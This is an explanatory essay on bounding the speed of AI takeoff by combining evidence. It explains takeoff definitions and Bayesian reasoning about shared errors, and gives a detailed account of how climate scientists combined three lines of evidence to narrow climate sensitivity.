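# Combining independent evidence to bound the speed of AI takeoff

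## What takeoff speed is and why evidence about it might be combined

AI takeoff is the stage in which AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities improve during that stage. Estimates range from a few months to many decades, and they come from sources that have little in common, such as economic growth models, surveys of AI company staff and the long history of world output. Climate scientists had a similar problem estimating how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, and in 2020 a group of them narrowed the range by formally combining three lines of evidence. Doing the same for AI requires a definition of speed precise enough to measure, and some reason to think that the different kinds of evidence are not all wrong in the same way.

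### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that Good's argument implicitly requires this process to repeat, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research than it is.

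*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into two steps. AI systems that can do research enlarge a company's effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which repeat the process. If AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's computing power alone could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day and that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day.

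Better AI could also speed up chip design, but new chips need factories that take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. Most analysis therefore focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capable AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the term *software intelligence explosion* for the case in which software progress alone makes AI advance faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays constant.

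Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the definition exact. Write A for the level of AI technology and g for its growth rate, and fix both the amount of computing hardware and the number of human researchers. An explosion occurs if the ratio

d ln g / d ln A

stays above zero by some margin as A grows without limit. In words, each further 1% improvement in the technology raises the growth rate itself by at least some fixed fraction of a percent, however advanced the technology already is. A temporary burst of faster progress does not qualify.

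Automating AI research does not guarantee such an explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish two conditions that Good treated as one. The first is that AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. The second is that AI contributes enough to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. Diminishing returns can allow the first condition to hold without the second. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the difficulty can grow faster than the workforce, even if every improvement enlarges that workforce. Chan and colleagues list other constraints: experiments need computing power, models need data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can last three months or more, even if AI designs it.

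### Measures of speed

The most literal measure of takeoff speed is the time between two named capability levels. According to the online catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted clock time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used endpoints that are easier to pin down. It measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The median result was three years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that it would take about one year to get from a "superhuman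 coder" to AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A superhuman coder is an AI that matches the best human coder on AI research tasks but works faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The three-year and one-year figures cover different stretches of progress, so they are not estimates of the same quantity.

A speed-up factor compares two rates of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask how many weeks of software progress without AI help would equal one week with it; if the answer is five, the factor is 5. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic also uses a factor in its safety policy, which defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The two measures differ slightly because Kokotajlo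 and Lifland compare the present with a hypothetical present in which researchers have no AI help, while Anthropic compares it with an actual past in which computing power and staff numbers also differed.

Both comparisons appear in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

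One can also ask only whether progress accelerates, meaning whether its growth rate rises. A technology that doubles every year improves by ever larger amounts, but its growth rate is constant, so it does not accelerate in this sense. Tadepalli ran simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. Even if we knew that progress would accelerate, we still wouldn't know how many years takeoff would last.

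Other definitions are based on AI's effects. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Output and technology depend on factories, laboratories and regulators as well as AI, so they can lag far behind AI capabilities.

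Some figures from Kokotajlo and Lifland show how far the measures can come apart. They estimate how long human researchers, without AI help or extra computing power, would need to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence: about 4 years to reach an AI that matches the best human researchers, another 19 to reach one vastly better than they are, and another 95 to reach AI that is superhuman at everything. That makes 118 years of human work. (These are medians of very wide distributions. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million.)

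Suppose the superhuman coder multiplies the pace of research by 5, as forecast, and later systems add nothing to that. The 118 years of work would then take about 24. Judged by the factor, this takeoff is very fast, far past Anthropic's threshold. But it is slow by Bostrom's definition, which uses elapsed time, and it is not an explosion by Tadepalli's criterion, because the growth rate jumps once and never rises again. In the actual forecast, the factor rises from 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000, so the same work takes roughly one year. Even an accurate measurement of the factor therefore doesn't determine how many years a takeoff lasts without a model of how the factor will change.

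### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The one-year forecast is very uncertain. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so takeoff could last anywhere from three months to more than seventy years. Evidence of a different kind might narrow this range, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives a way to calculate by how much.

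The calculation starts from a *prior*, which is the probability of each possible value before considering the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of seeing the evidence if a given value were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each value, then rescaling so the results add up to 100%, gives the *posterior*, which is the probability of each value after considering the evidence.

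A tank of water is at a whole number of degrees, with every value from 10 to 30 equally probable before it is measured. A thermometer shows the right temperature half the time, one degree too high a quarter of the time and one degree too low a quarter of the time. It shows 20. The chance of that reading is 1/2 if the water is at 20 degrees, 1/4 if it is at 19 or 21, and zero at any other temperature. The prior was flat, so the posterior has the same proportions, with 50% for 20 degrees and 25% each for 19 and 21.

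A second thermometer of the same quality also shows 20. Suppose different technicians calibrated the two against different references, so their errors are unrelated. For the water to be at 20, both readings must be right, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For it to be at 19, both must be a degree too high, which has a chance of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. For it to be at 21, both must be a degree too low, which also has a chance of 1/16. Rescaling these chances to add up to 1 gives 20 degrees a probability of 67%.

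Suppose instead that one technician calibrated both thermometers against the same faulty reference, and that this is their only source of error. Both are then always wrong by the same amount. Once the first shows 20, the second will also show 20, whether the true temperature is 19, 20 or 21 degrees, so the second reading does not change the posterior.

| True temperature | After one reading | After two readings, separate errors | After two readings, shared error |
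|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 21 | 25% | 17% | 25% |

(Percentages are rounded.)

Multiplying the two likelihoods was valid when the errors were separate because of *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true temperature, knowing one thermometer's error doesn't help predict the other's. Only the errors have to be unrelated. The readings will usually be close together because both depend on the same water, but they can be useful even when they disagree. If the separately calibrated second thermometer had shown 21, that would have ruled out 19 degrees and left 20 and 21 equally probable.

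An analyst who did not know about the shared reference would multiply anyway and assign 20 degrees a probability of 67%, when the evidence supports only 50%. With four thermometers calibrated against that reference, all showing 20, the same mistake would give 89%. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the readings, because matching 20s look the same whether the errors are separate or shared, and would have to find out how the technician calibrated the thermometers.

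Real errors usually overlap only in part. For n equally good estimates, each with a typical error of σ and with a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the typical error of their average is

σ √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging five estimates with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to 45% of a single estimate's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five estimates reduces it only to 77%, and adding more estimates of the same sort cannot reduce it below 71%.

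### Bounds and the evidence on AI

Bounding a quantity means giving little probability to values beyond some limit, at one end or both. For takeoff, a bound at the fast end might be a less than 5% chance of getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in under three months, and a bound at the slow end might be a less than 5% chance of that taking more than twenty years. Evidence can help with one end and not the other. For instance, the length of training runs is a reason to doubt that takeoff could be over in days, but not that it could last for decades. Even at the fast end, a company might get around this limit by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

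Five kinds of evidence bear on takeoff speed, each with its own method of interpretation. Models of the feedback loop use estimates of how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces to calculate whether progress would accelerate, and how sharply. Trends in compute, efficiency and measured capability show how fast AI has improved so far and with what inputs. Measurements inside AI companies provide estimates of how much AI is already speeding up their work. Economic history and the record of past technologies show how often growth has accelerated before, and over what periods. Expert forecasts are the judgments of people who have usually looked at some of the other four kinds of evidence.

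That overlap is a reason for caution when the streams agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. The report is about when human-level AI will arrive, not how fast it will then improve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues took the consistency of "independent methods" to strengthen the signal, but warned that all the methods share significant limitations. How much it strengthens the signal depends on how many of the methods rely on the same data or assumptions.

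Some of the evidence about takeoff speed clearly overlaps. Tadepalli's model of the feedback loop estimates capability growth from time horizons that METR measured, so it partly restates a capability trend. When Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they said METR's Anthropic assessment had influenced them most. Treating the assessment and the forecast as independent would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

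Before any calculation, we therefore need to know whether the method that climate scientists used works for a quantity as hard to define as takeoff speed, and which of the five streams of evidence have errors independent enough to justify multiplying their likelihoods.

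## How climate scientists combined three lines of evidence

Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but did not say how likely the true value was to fall in that range. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range, despite three decades of improvements in satellites, models and geological records. The IPCC put the probability that the true value lay in this range at 66% or more.

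Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, narrowed the 66% range to 2.6–3.9 K. The 25 authors came from many specialties because the evidence runs from cloud physics to fossil shells, and few scientists know more than one or two parts of it well. They attributed the narrower range to a better understanding of how clouds and other parts of the climate respond to warming, and to agreement among three lines of evidence that looked largely independent of one another.

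### One quantity and one equation

Some earlier estimates disagreed because they were of different things. "Sensitivity" can mean the warming when carbon dioxide reaches double its old level, or the warming after the deep ocean has fully adjusted, which takes more than a thousand years. Sherwood and colleagues therefore began by choosing one measure, which they called S. They took the first 150 years of the climate's response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and extrapolated to the warming at which the planet would stop gaining heat. They then halved that warming, since a quadrupling is two doublings.

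This experiment can only be run in climate models. The paper uses S as a compromise, close enough both to the past changes that supply the evidence and to the warming expected this century. S is also close to the traditional measure. In very long simulations, the full warming from one doubling was 6% higher than S on average, and the paper assigns an uncertainty of 20% to that ratio.

One equation for the planet's energy balance connects S to the evidence:

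ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

Here ΔN is the change in the net flow of energy into the planet, in watts per square metre. ΔF is the *forcing*, the part of that change caused directly by an outside influence such as added carbon dioxide. ΔT is the warming, and λ is the *climate feedback parameter*, the change in the net flow for each degree of warming. In a stable climate λ is negative, because a warmer planet sends more energy back to space.

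Warming stops when ΔN returns to zero, so

S = −ΔF(doubled CO₂) / λ

The best estimate of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 4.0 watts per square metre. The best estimate of λ was −1.30, which means each degree of warming offsets 1.30 watts per square metre of that forcing. Dividing 4.0 by 1.30 gives about 3.1 K of warming per doubling.

λ is itself a sum of separate feedbacks. If the planet warmed and nothing else about it changed, the extra heat radiation would make λ about −3.2. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. These and a few smaller effects add about 1.45. Changes in clouds add another 0.45, which brings the total to −1.30. Clouds are also the main source of uncertainty. The standard deviation is 0.33 for the cloud feedback and 0.44 for λ as a whole, so clouds account for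 more than half of the variance.

Much of the later analysis depended on this equation because it let climate scientists compare satellite data with ice-age geology. It is far from obvious that AI progress has an equivalent.

### Why the upper tail is long

The uncertainty in λ is symmetric, but the resulting uncertainty in S is not. With the forcing fixed at 4.0, moving λ by one or two standard deviations in each direction gives these values:

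| λ | S |
|---|---|
| −2.18 | 1.8 K |
| −1.74 | 2.3 K |
| −1.30 | 3.1 K |
| −0.86 | 4.7 K |
| −0.42 | 9.5 K |

S is a fixed number divided by λ. As λ approaches zero, the planet sheds hardly any extra energy per degree of warming, so the warming needed to restore balance grows without limit. Lowering S from 3.1 K to 2 K would take an undiscovered feedback of about −0.70, while raising it by the same 1.1 K would take only about +0.35. Evidence about feedbacks is therefore much better at ruling out low values of S than high ones. Simple models of AI research have a similar upper tail, because small changes in their inputs can turn fading progress into explosive growth.

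### The three lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is knowledge of the feedback processes. Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback separately, using satellite observations, physical theory, detailed simulations of small patches of cloud, and global climate models. On its own, this evidence gave a median climate sensitivity of 3.1 K and a 66% range of 2.3–4.6 K.

A list of feedbacks may be incomplete, so the scientists checked their total against satellite data. Clouds respond to temperature within days, so year-to-year changes in the planet's energy balance should reflect every kind of cloud, including any missing from the list. The best satellite studies of those changes put λ between −1.13 and −1.25, with errors of about 0.5, which is close to the list's total of −1.30. The scientists saw a possible missing feedback as a reason to widen their estimate and the satellite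 check as a reason to narrow it. They could not measure either effect precisely, so they left the estimate unchanged.

The second line of evidence is the warming since the nineteenth century. Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, the world warmed by about 1.03 K, and the net flow of energy into the planet rose by about 0.6 watts per square metre. The forcing is much less certain, with a median of 1.83 watts per square metre and a 90% range from −0.03 to 2.71. Most of that uncertainty comes from aerosols, tiny airborne particles (many of them from burning fuel) that reflect sunlight and alter clouds. If aerosol cooling was strong, then a small net forcing produced all the warming, and S is high.

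Some researchers estimate aerosol cooling by calculating how much of it would reconcile a climate model with the observed warming. Sherwood and colleagues avoided those estimates because including them would have meant using the temperature record twice, once to set the forcing and again to infer S. As a result, they had to accept a wider range of forcing.

Putting these figures into the energy balance gives a most likely sensitivity of 2.5 K. But the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and warming in the west increases low cloud cover over the tropics, which reflects more sunlight. If the eastern Pacific eventually catches up, as climate models predict, this cooling effect will weaken. The scientists call the resulting difference between historical and long-run feedback the *pattern effect*. They estimated that λ was about 0.5 more negative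 over the historical period than it will be in the long run, with a 90% range from 0 to 1.

That correction moved the most likely value from 2.5 K to 3.8 K. The 1.3 K shift is as wide as the final 66% range from all the evidence together, and estimating the correction required climate models. The correction also removed most of the historical record's power to limit high values. With a prior that gives equal probability to all values of S up to 20 K, the historical evidence gives a 90% range of 2.8–18.6 K.

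The third line comes from ancient climates. About 20,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the world was about 5 K colder than in pre-industrial times (standard deviation 1 K). Ice sheets reflected more sunlight, the air held less greenhouse gas and more dust, and there was less vegetation. Together these changes produced a forcing of −8.43 (standard deviation 2). Because the planet had had time to come into balance, the estimate is simply 5 × 4.0 / 8.43 ≈ 2.4 K.

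The simple figure again needed correcting, because feedbacks in a cold, icy world may differ from feedbacks today. Most studies suggest that they were more strongly negative. The scientists allowed for an average difference of 0.5 in λ at 5 K of cooling, with a likely range from 0 to 1. By itself, this correction raises the ice-age figure from 2.4 K to about 2.8 K.

They combined evidence from the ice age with evidence from a warm period about three million years ago, in the middle of the Pliocene epoch. The two estimates have different sources of error. Air bubbles in ice cores preserve a record of ice-age carbon dioxide but do not go back to the Pliocene, so researchers infer Pliocene levels from indirect chemical traces. Uncertainty about the size and effect of the large northern ice sheets matters for the ice-age estimate but barely affects the Pliocene one. Together, the two periods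 favoured values from 1.5 to 5 K, with the highest likelihood at about 2.5 K.

The historical and ice-age corrections have the same form. For each past period the authors wrote

ΔN = ΔF + (λ − Δλ)ΔT

where Δλ is the difference between the long-term feedback they wanted and the feedback that operated at the time. Without this term the three lines would have been estimates of three different quantities, and combining them would have made little sense.

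### Multiplying the likelihoods

The combination follows Bayes' rule. To a good approximation,

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(history | λ) × p(ancient climates | λ)

The first term on the right is the probability of each value of λ given the process evidence and a prior. The other two are the likelihoods of the observed temperature changes. Multiplying them assumes conditional independence. Under that assumption, for example, learning the true strength of aerosol cooling since 1850 would not change how we read the evidence on cloud processes or the ice age.

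A computer drew about 20 billion combinations of feedbacks, forcings and corrections. For each one, it calculated how much the temperature should have changed in each period, and gave the combination more weight the closer the calculated change was to the observed change. The distribution of S across the weighted combinations is the posterior.

Lines of evidence can give different ranges and still be useful. In an example from Sherwood and colleagues, one line shows that climate sensitivity (S) is above 3 K and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 K, so together they put it between 3 and 4 K.

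The combined result had a median of 3.1 K, a 66% range of 2.6–3.9 K and a 90% range of 2.3–4.7 K. The IPCC had given the traditional range of 1.5–4.5 K a probability of at least 66%. In the combined result, its probability was 93%. Nearly all the narrowing was at the low end.

The historical record set the strongest single limit at the low end. The world has already warmed by about 1 K, from a forcing almost certainly smaller than that of a doubling of CO2, and it has not finished responding. But all three lines of evidence count against values below 2 K, so the lower limit doesn't depend on any one of them.

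The ice age gave the strongest upper limit on S. If S were 6 K, the energy balance would imply an ice age about 8 K colder than pre-industrial times, even after the correction for cold-climate feedbacks, but the geological estimate is 5 K. The process evidence gave a weaker upper limit. The historical record gave almost none, because aerosol cooling and the pattern effect could both be masking much of the warming that a sensitive climate would eventually produce.

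### Shared errors

The three lines could not be wholly independent, if only because the authors used global climate models somewhere in all of them. To test for dependence, they asked whether any particular mistake would distort two lines at once, and in which directions.

They call the dependence *reinforcing* if a mistake would push two lines the same way. Multiplying their likelihoods then gives too narrow a range, as it did for the thermometers that shared a faulty reference. For example, modellers know how much the world warmed in the twentieth century, and they may have discarded otherwise plausible models that failed to reproduce it. If something in the historical record makes the climate look less sensitive than it is, the surviving models would have the same bias, and so would any feedback estimates that relied on them. To guard against this, the paper supports each important feedback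 with evidence that modellers had not tuned to past warming, such as satellite observations and detailed cloud simulations.

Dependence is *buffered* if the same mistake would push two lines of evidence in opposite directions. For example, if clouds are less sensitive to the pattern of ocean warming than models suggest, the correction to the historical record would be too large, and the historical estimate of S too high. The same mistake would make the estimate from ancient climates too low, because cool regions changed more than warm ones in those climates. Combining the two estimates cancels part of the error.

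An error in the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide also moves the two estimates of S in opposite directions. If the forcing is larger than 4.0 watts per square meter, the net forcing since 1850 was also larger, which lowers the historical estimate. A larger value raises the ice-age estimate, because low carbon dioxide was only one of several influences cooling the planet then. Sherwood and colleagues ignored this buffered dependence because leaving it out can only make the final range too wide.

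The scientists found one dependence that worried them because it could bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. Climate models do not reproduce the uneven warming of the Pacific. The scientists think this warming pattern is probably temporary, but it could be a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models lack. In that case, the pattern correction to the historical evidence is too large and the process evidence omits a negative feedback, so both lines would overestimate S.

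To see how much this mattered, they assumed that half the variance of the pattern correction was an error common to both lines. That gave a shared error in λ of 0.21, alongside separate errors of 0.39 in the process evidence and 0.51 in the historical evidence. When they treated all errors as independent, the two lines together gave a 90% range for S of 2.2–6.9 K. Accounting for the shared error widened the range to 2.1–7.4 K.

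The change is small because the shared error is small. Errors combine through their variances, not their standard deviations, and the shared variance is about 0.04, compared with 0.15 and 0.26 for the separate parts. If better data reduced the separate errors but not the shared one, the shared error would make up a growing part of the total, as the authors recognised.

An error that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. The authors argued that a strong unknown feedback would have left traces in the historical or ancient record unless a second, unrelated surprise cancelled it. That is reasonable for a physical feedback, but a mistake in the energy-balance equation or in the definition of S could affect every line of evidence without leaving such traces.

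### Evidence left out

Two kinds of evidence did not get their own likelihood in the main calculation. One was a set of statistical relationships known as *emergent constraints*. Across a collection of climate models, some feature of today's climate may correlate with sensitivity, so measuring that feature in the real world suggests which models are more likely to be right. Seventeen such relationships all gave sensitivities between 2.8 and 4.2 K, but they all depended on overlapping collections of models, and some used the same cloud observations as the process evidence. When other researchers tried five older relationships on a newer generation of models, four failed. Sherwood and colleagues used this evidence only in a side test, where it moved the 66% range up by 0.1 K.

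The other was expert opinion about S, which earlier studies had sometimes used as a prior. The authors objected that experts' estimates do not fully represent what is known about feedbacks and are not independent of the other evidence, especially the temperature record. An expert who says 3 K has probably already seen the studies of historical warming and the ice ages, so multiplying that opinion by the likelihoods from the same studies would count them twice.

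The calculation still relied on expert judgment for its inputs, such as a forcing of −1.0 with a standard deviation of 1 for ice-age dust, or a pattern correction of +0.5 rather than +0.2. Readers can dispute each of these judgments on its own evidence, which is much harder to do with an overall opinion about S.

### How much the result depended on each choice

The scientists repeated the calculation with different choices. In a *leave-one-out test*, they removed one line of evidence to see how much the result changed.

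| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| Process evidence removed | 2.4–4.1 K | 2.0–5.2 K |
| Prior uniform in S | 2.8–4.5 K | 2.4–5.7 K |
| Prior uniform in S, process evidence removed | 2.8–5.2 K | 2.3–6.9 K |
| Surprises made more probable | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–4.9 K |
| Emergent constraints added | 2.7–4.0 K | 2.4–4.8 K |

Removing the historical record, the warm Pliocene or the ice age, one at a time, never extended the 90% range below 2.0 K or above 5.1 K. These tests also put a generous upper limit on the damage from dependence between any two lines, because dropping one of two lines that share an error removes both the double counting and any independent information in that line. The tests are less useful against an error in all three lines, because the remaining two still share it.

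The choice of prior mattered more than most of the evidence. The main calculation treated all values of each separate feedback as equally probable beforehand, which favored low values of S. Values of S between 2 and 3 K correspond to a range of λ about 0.67 wide, while values between 8 and 9 K correspond to a range only 0.06 wide. The prior therefore made the lower interval twelve times as probable as the higher one.

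The alternative, treating all values of S up to 20 K as equally probable, raised the upper end of the 66% range from 3.9 K to 4.5 K. Sherwood and colleagues preferred the first prior because the second makes high values of S so probable that the separate feedbacks must tend to cancel. Learning about sea ice would then change our beliefs about clouds, with no physical reason for it. AI forecasters face the same choice, since a flat prior on a growth parameter is not flat on the number of years that growth takes.

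The evidence was strong enough to make the lower bound nearly the same under both priors. The upper bound depended more on the prior, especially without the process evidence, when the top of the 90% range rose to 6.9 K. The authors concluded that under any reasonable set of choices the 66% range stays within 2.3–4.5 K and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7 K, and they advised more caution about the 90% range.

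### Storylines

A reader who distrusts the probabilities can instead list everything that would have to be true for S to have an extreme value, given all the evidence. Stevens and colleagues proposed this method in 2016 and called the lists "storylines". Sherwood and colleagues adopted it alongside their calculation.

| Line of evidence | For S of about 1.5 K or less | For S above 4.5 K |
|---|---|---|
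| Processes | Low clouds slow the warming, contrary to satellite data and detailed simulations, or another type of cloud has a strong braking effect that nobody has seen | Clouds amplify warming more than satellite data and simulations suggest |
| Warming since 1850 | Aerosols have cooled the planet hardly at all, or the long-term warming of the ocean will be far more uneven than expected and aerosol cooling is no more than moderate | Aerosols have cooled the planet about as much as is plausible, or the pattern effect is at the high end of expectations |
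| Ancient climates | The Pliocene was much less warm, and the ice age less cold, than geologists infer, or feedbacks change far more in warm climates than expected and past forcings were larger | Ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age world much less than expected, or feedbacks in cold climates were far more strongly negative than today's |

For an extreme value to be correct, every condition in its column must hold. The conditions in the low column are harder to meet, because those in the high column only require each quantity to be at one end of its plausible range. The researchers were therefore more confident in their lower bound than in their upper one.

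The lists also show where one cause could affect more than one line of evidence. Very uneven long-term ocean warming appears in the low column under the historical record, but it would also imply a negative feedback that the process evidence has missed. One surprise could therefore meet the conditions in two rows, which is the same reinforcing dependence tested numerically in the paper.

To build a storyline, researchers only have to decide what would have to be wrong with each line of evidence, without choosing a prior or a shared equation. A storyline cannot produce a probability, but it shows sceptical readers which measurement to dispute and researchers which one to improve.

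### Criticism and later evidence

The same equations can produce a very different answer when the inputs change. Some statisticians object to letting the investigator choose the prior and prefer to compute it from the statistical model. Computing the prior this way, and correcting a fault in how the original calculation estimated some likelihoods, raises the combined estimate only slightly. Revising the inputs as well lowers the median to 2.16 K, with a 66% range of 1.75–2.7 K and a 90% range of 1.55–3.2 K. The new 66% range barely overlaps with the original one of 2.6–3.9 K.

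The revisions include a weaker feedback from low clouds, based on newer studies, and a larger gap between S and the full long-term warming. Another revision uses a smaller forcing ΔF in the formula −ΔF/λ, on the grounds that ΔF should come from the same straight-line fit as λ. In most climate models, the feedback weakens during the 150 years after carbon dioxide quadruples, so a straight line fitted through the whole period starts too low and implies a forcing about 14% smaller than the true one. Multiplying the original forcing of 4.0 by 0.86 lowers the central process estimate from 3.1 K to about 2.6 K.

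Sherwood and colleagues had noticed the mismatch. They argued that it affects only feedback estimates from global climate models, not those from theory, satellites or detailed cloud simulations, so its overall effect on the feedback values was under 5% and they could neglect it. The disagreement is about whether those other estimates represent the average feedback over the full 150 years. If they do, the correction applies to them too.

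Whoever is right, the robustness tests were poorly suited to catching this kind of mistake. The process and historical calculations use the forcing in the same way, so an error in it would push both results up or both down, and removing either line of evidence would leave the error in the other. This reinforcing error would come from how the data were interpreted rather than from the data themselves.

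The IPCC's 2021 report drew heavily on the 2020 assessment when it raised the lower end of its 66% range from 1.5 to 2.5 K. It also gave a 90% range of 2–5 K, but with only "medium confidence" in the upper bound. Marvel and Webb (2025) say in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that this was largely because the individual lines of evidence did not all support the same upper limit.

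When the lines of evidence are multiplied together, one that cannot rule out high values does not weaken one that can. The IPCC's caution still has some merit, because a bound that rests mainly on one line is only as reliable as that line. The leave-one-out tests partly address this concern, because the top of the 90% range stayed at or below 5.1 K without the ice age evidence. However, that result is partly due to a prior that already gave high values little probability.

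The ice-age evidence has shifted. Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, compared its figures with a temperature reconstruction published that year by Tierney and colleagues. The assessment put the cooling at 5 K, with a 95% range of 3–7 K, while Tierney and colleagues put it at 6.1 K, with a range of only 5.7–6.5 K. Under the simple energy balance, with no correction for cold-climate feedbacks, the assessment's inputs give a 90% range for S of 1.17–3.69 K and those of Tierney and colleagues give 2.61–4.72 K. The newer reconstruction may be too cold and its range too narrow, because it relied on a single climate model, whereas the assessment's estimate drew on many studies. Even so, the ice-age evidence did the most to limit high sensitivity, and that limit depends a good deal on which temperature estimate is used.

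Other work lowers the estimate. Cooper and colleagues (2024) found that the ice age had a pattern effect of its own, which the 2020 assessment had left out for lack of data, and that accounting for it lowers estimates of sensitivity. Marvel and Webb also warn that the correction to the historical record came from the ocean dataset that gives the largest pattern effect, so the correction may have been too large and its uncertainty range too narrow.

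They raise a more general difficulty, which they call the "Twin Peaks" problem. When two likelihoods overlap only slightly, their product is a narrow peak where they overlap, so the more two lines of evidence disagree, the more certain the answer can look. Sometimes that certainty is justified. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, worked through a hypothetical case with satellite measurements of clouds and temperature, whose instruments had unrelated errors. A reading that suggested high sensitivity, taken alone, increased the standard deviation of the sensitivity estimate from 1.24 to 1.34 K. Adding a reading that suggested low sensitivity reduced it to 0.68 K.

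This reasoning holds only if both lines of evidence measure effects of the same quantity and their errors are estimated correctly. Poor overlap may mean that they measure different things. Marvel and Webb tested this by comparing two interpretations of the ice age, one in which feedbacks were the same as today's and one in which they could differ. With the 2020 assessment's inputs, the odds were 1.33 to 1 in favour of the interpretation that let feedbacks differ. With inputs from Tierney and colleagues, the odds were 0.93 to 1, slightly favouring the other. Both results are close to even, so the choice still rests mostly on physical judgment.

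Marvel and Webb propose to make such judgments explicit in three places. The first is the evidence. An assessment would pool the published studies instead of having experts read them and settle on a figure. It would use a *random-effects meta-analysis*, which allows studies to differ by more than their stated errors. For the ice-age cooling, this gives a 90% range of 4.8–5.9 K. Assuming that every study measures the same thing, with no unstated errors, gives 4.5–4.8 K, a narrow range that is hard to believe given how far apart the studies are.

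They recommend that the organisers agree in advance on one set of equations for the interpretive model. If the organisers can't agree, they should list several sets and average the results, giving more weight to the models under which the observed evidence was more probable. The 2020 assessment used one equation and varied some of its inputs in side tests. Averaging across several models would have included the disagreement about cold-climate feedbacks in the main result.

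Experts would then state priors for the individual parameters of the model, and the calculation would combine them. An expert whose prior fits the evidence badly would automatically lose influence. In one example, an expert is almost certain that λ is near −3. The evidence barely changes that expert's view but reduces its weight in the average to almost nothing. A weakness of this rule is that it gives more weight to a confident prior that happens to match the evidence, and an expert who has already seen the evidence can easily supply one.

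## Models of AI speeding up its own research

Sherwood and colleagues built their first line of evidence by estimating the strength of each climate feedback and adding up the results. The closest equivalent for AI is a family of economic models that weigh the growth of the automated research workforce against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Nearly all of these models use the same equation, so a flaw in it would affect nearly all of them.

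### Jones's law

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. It explains how the number of researchers could grow exponentially during the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant:

dA/dt = δ R^θ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of useful work a given set of chips can do. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.

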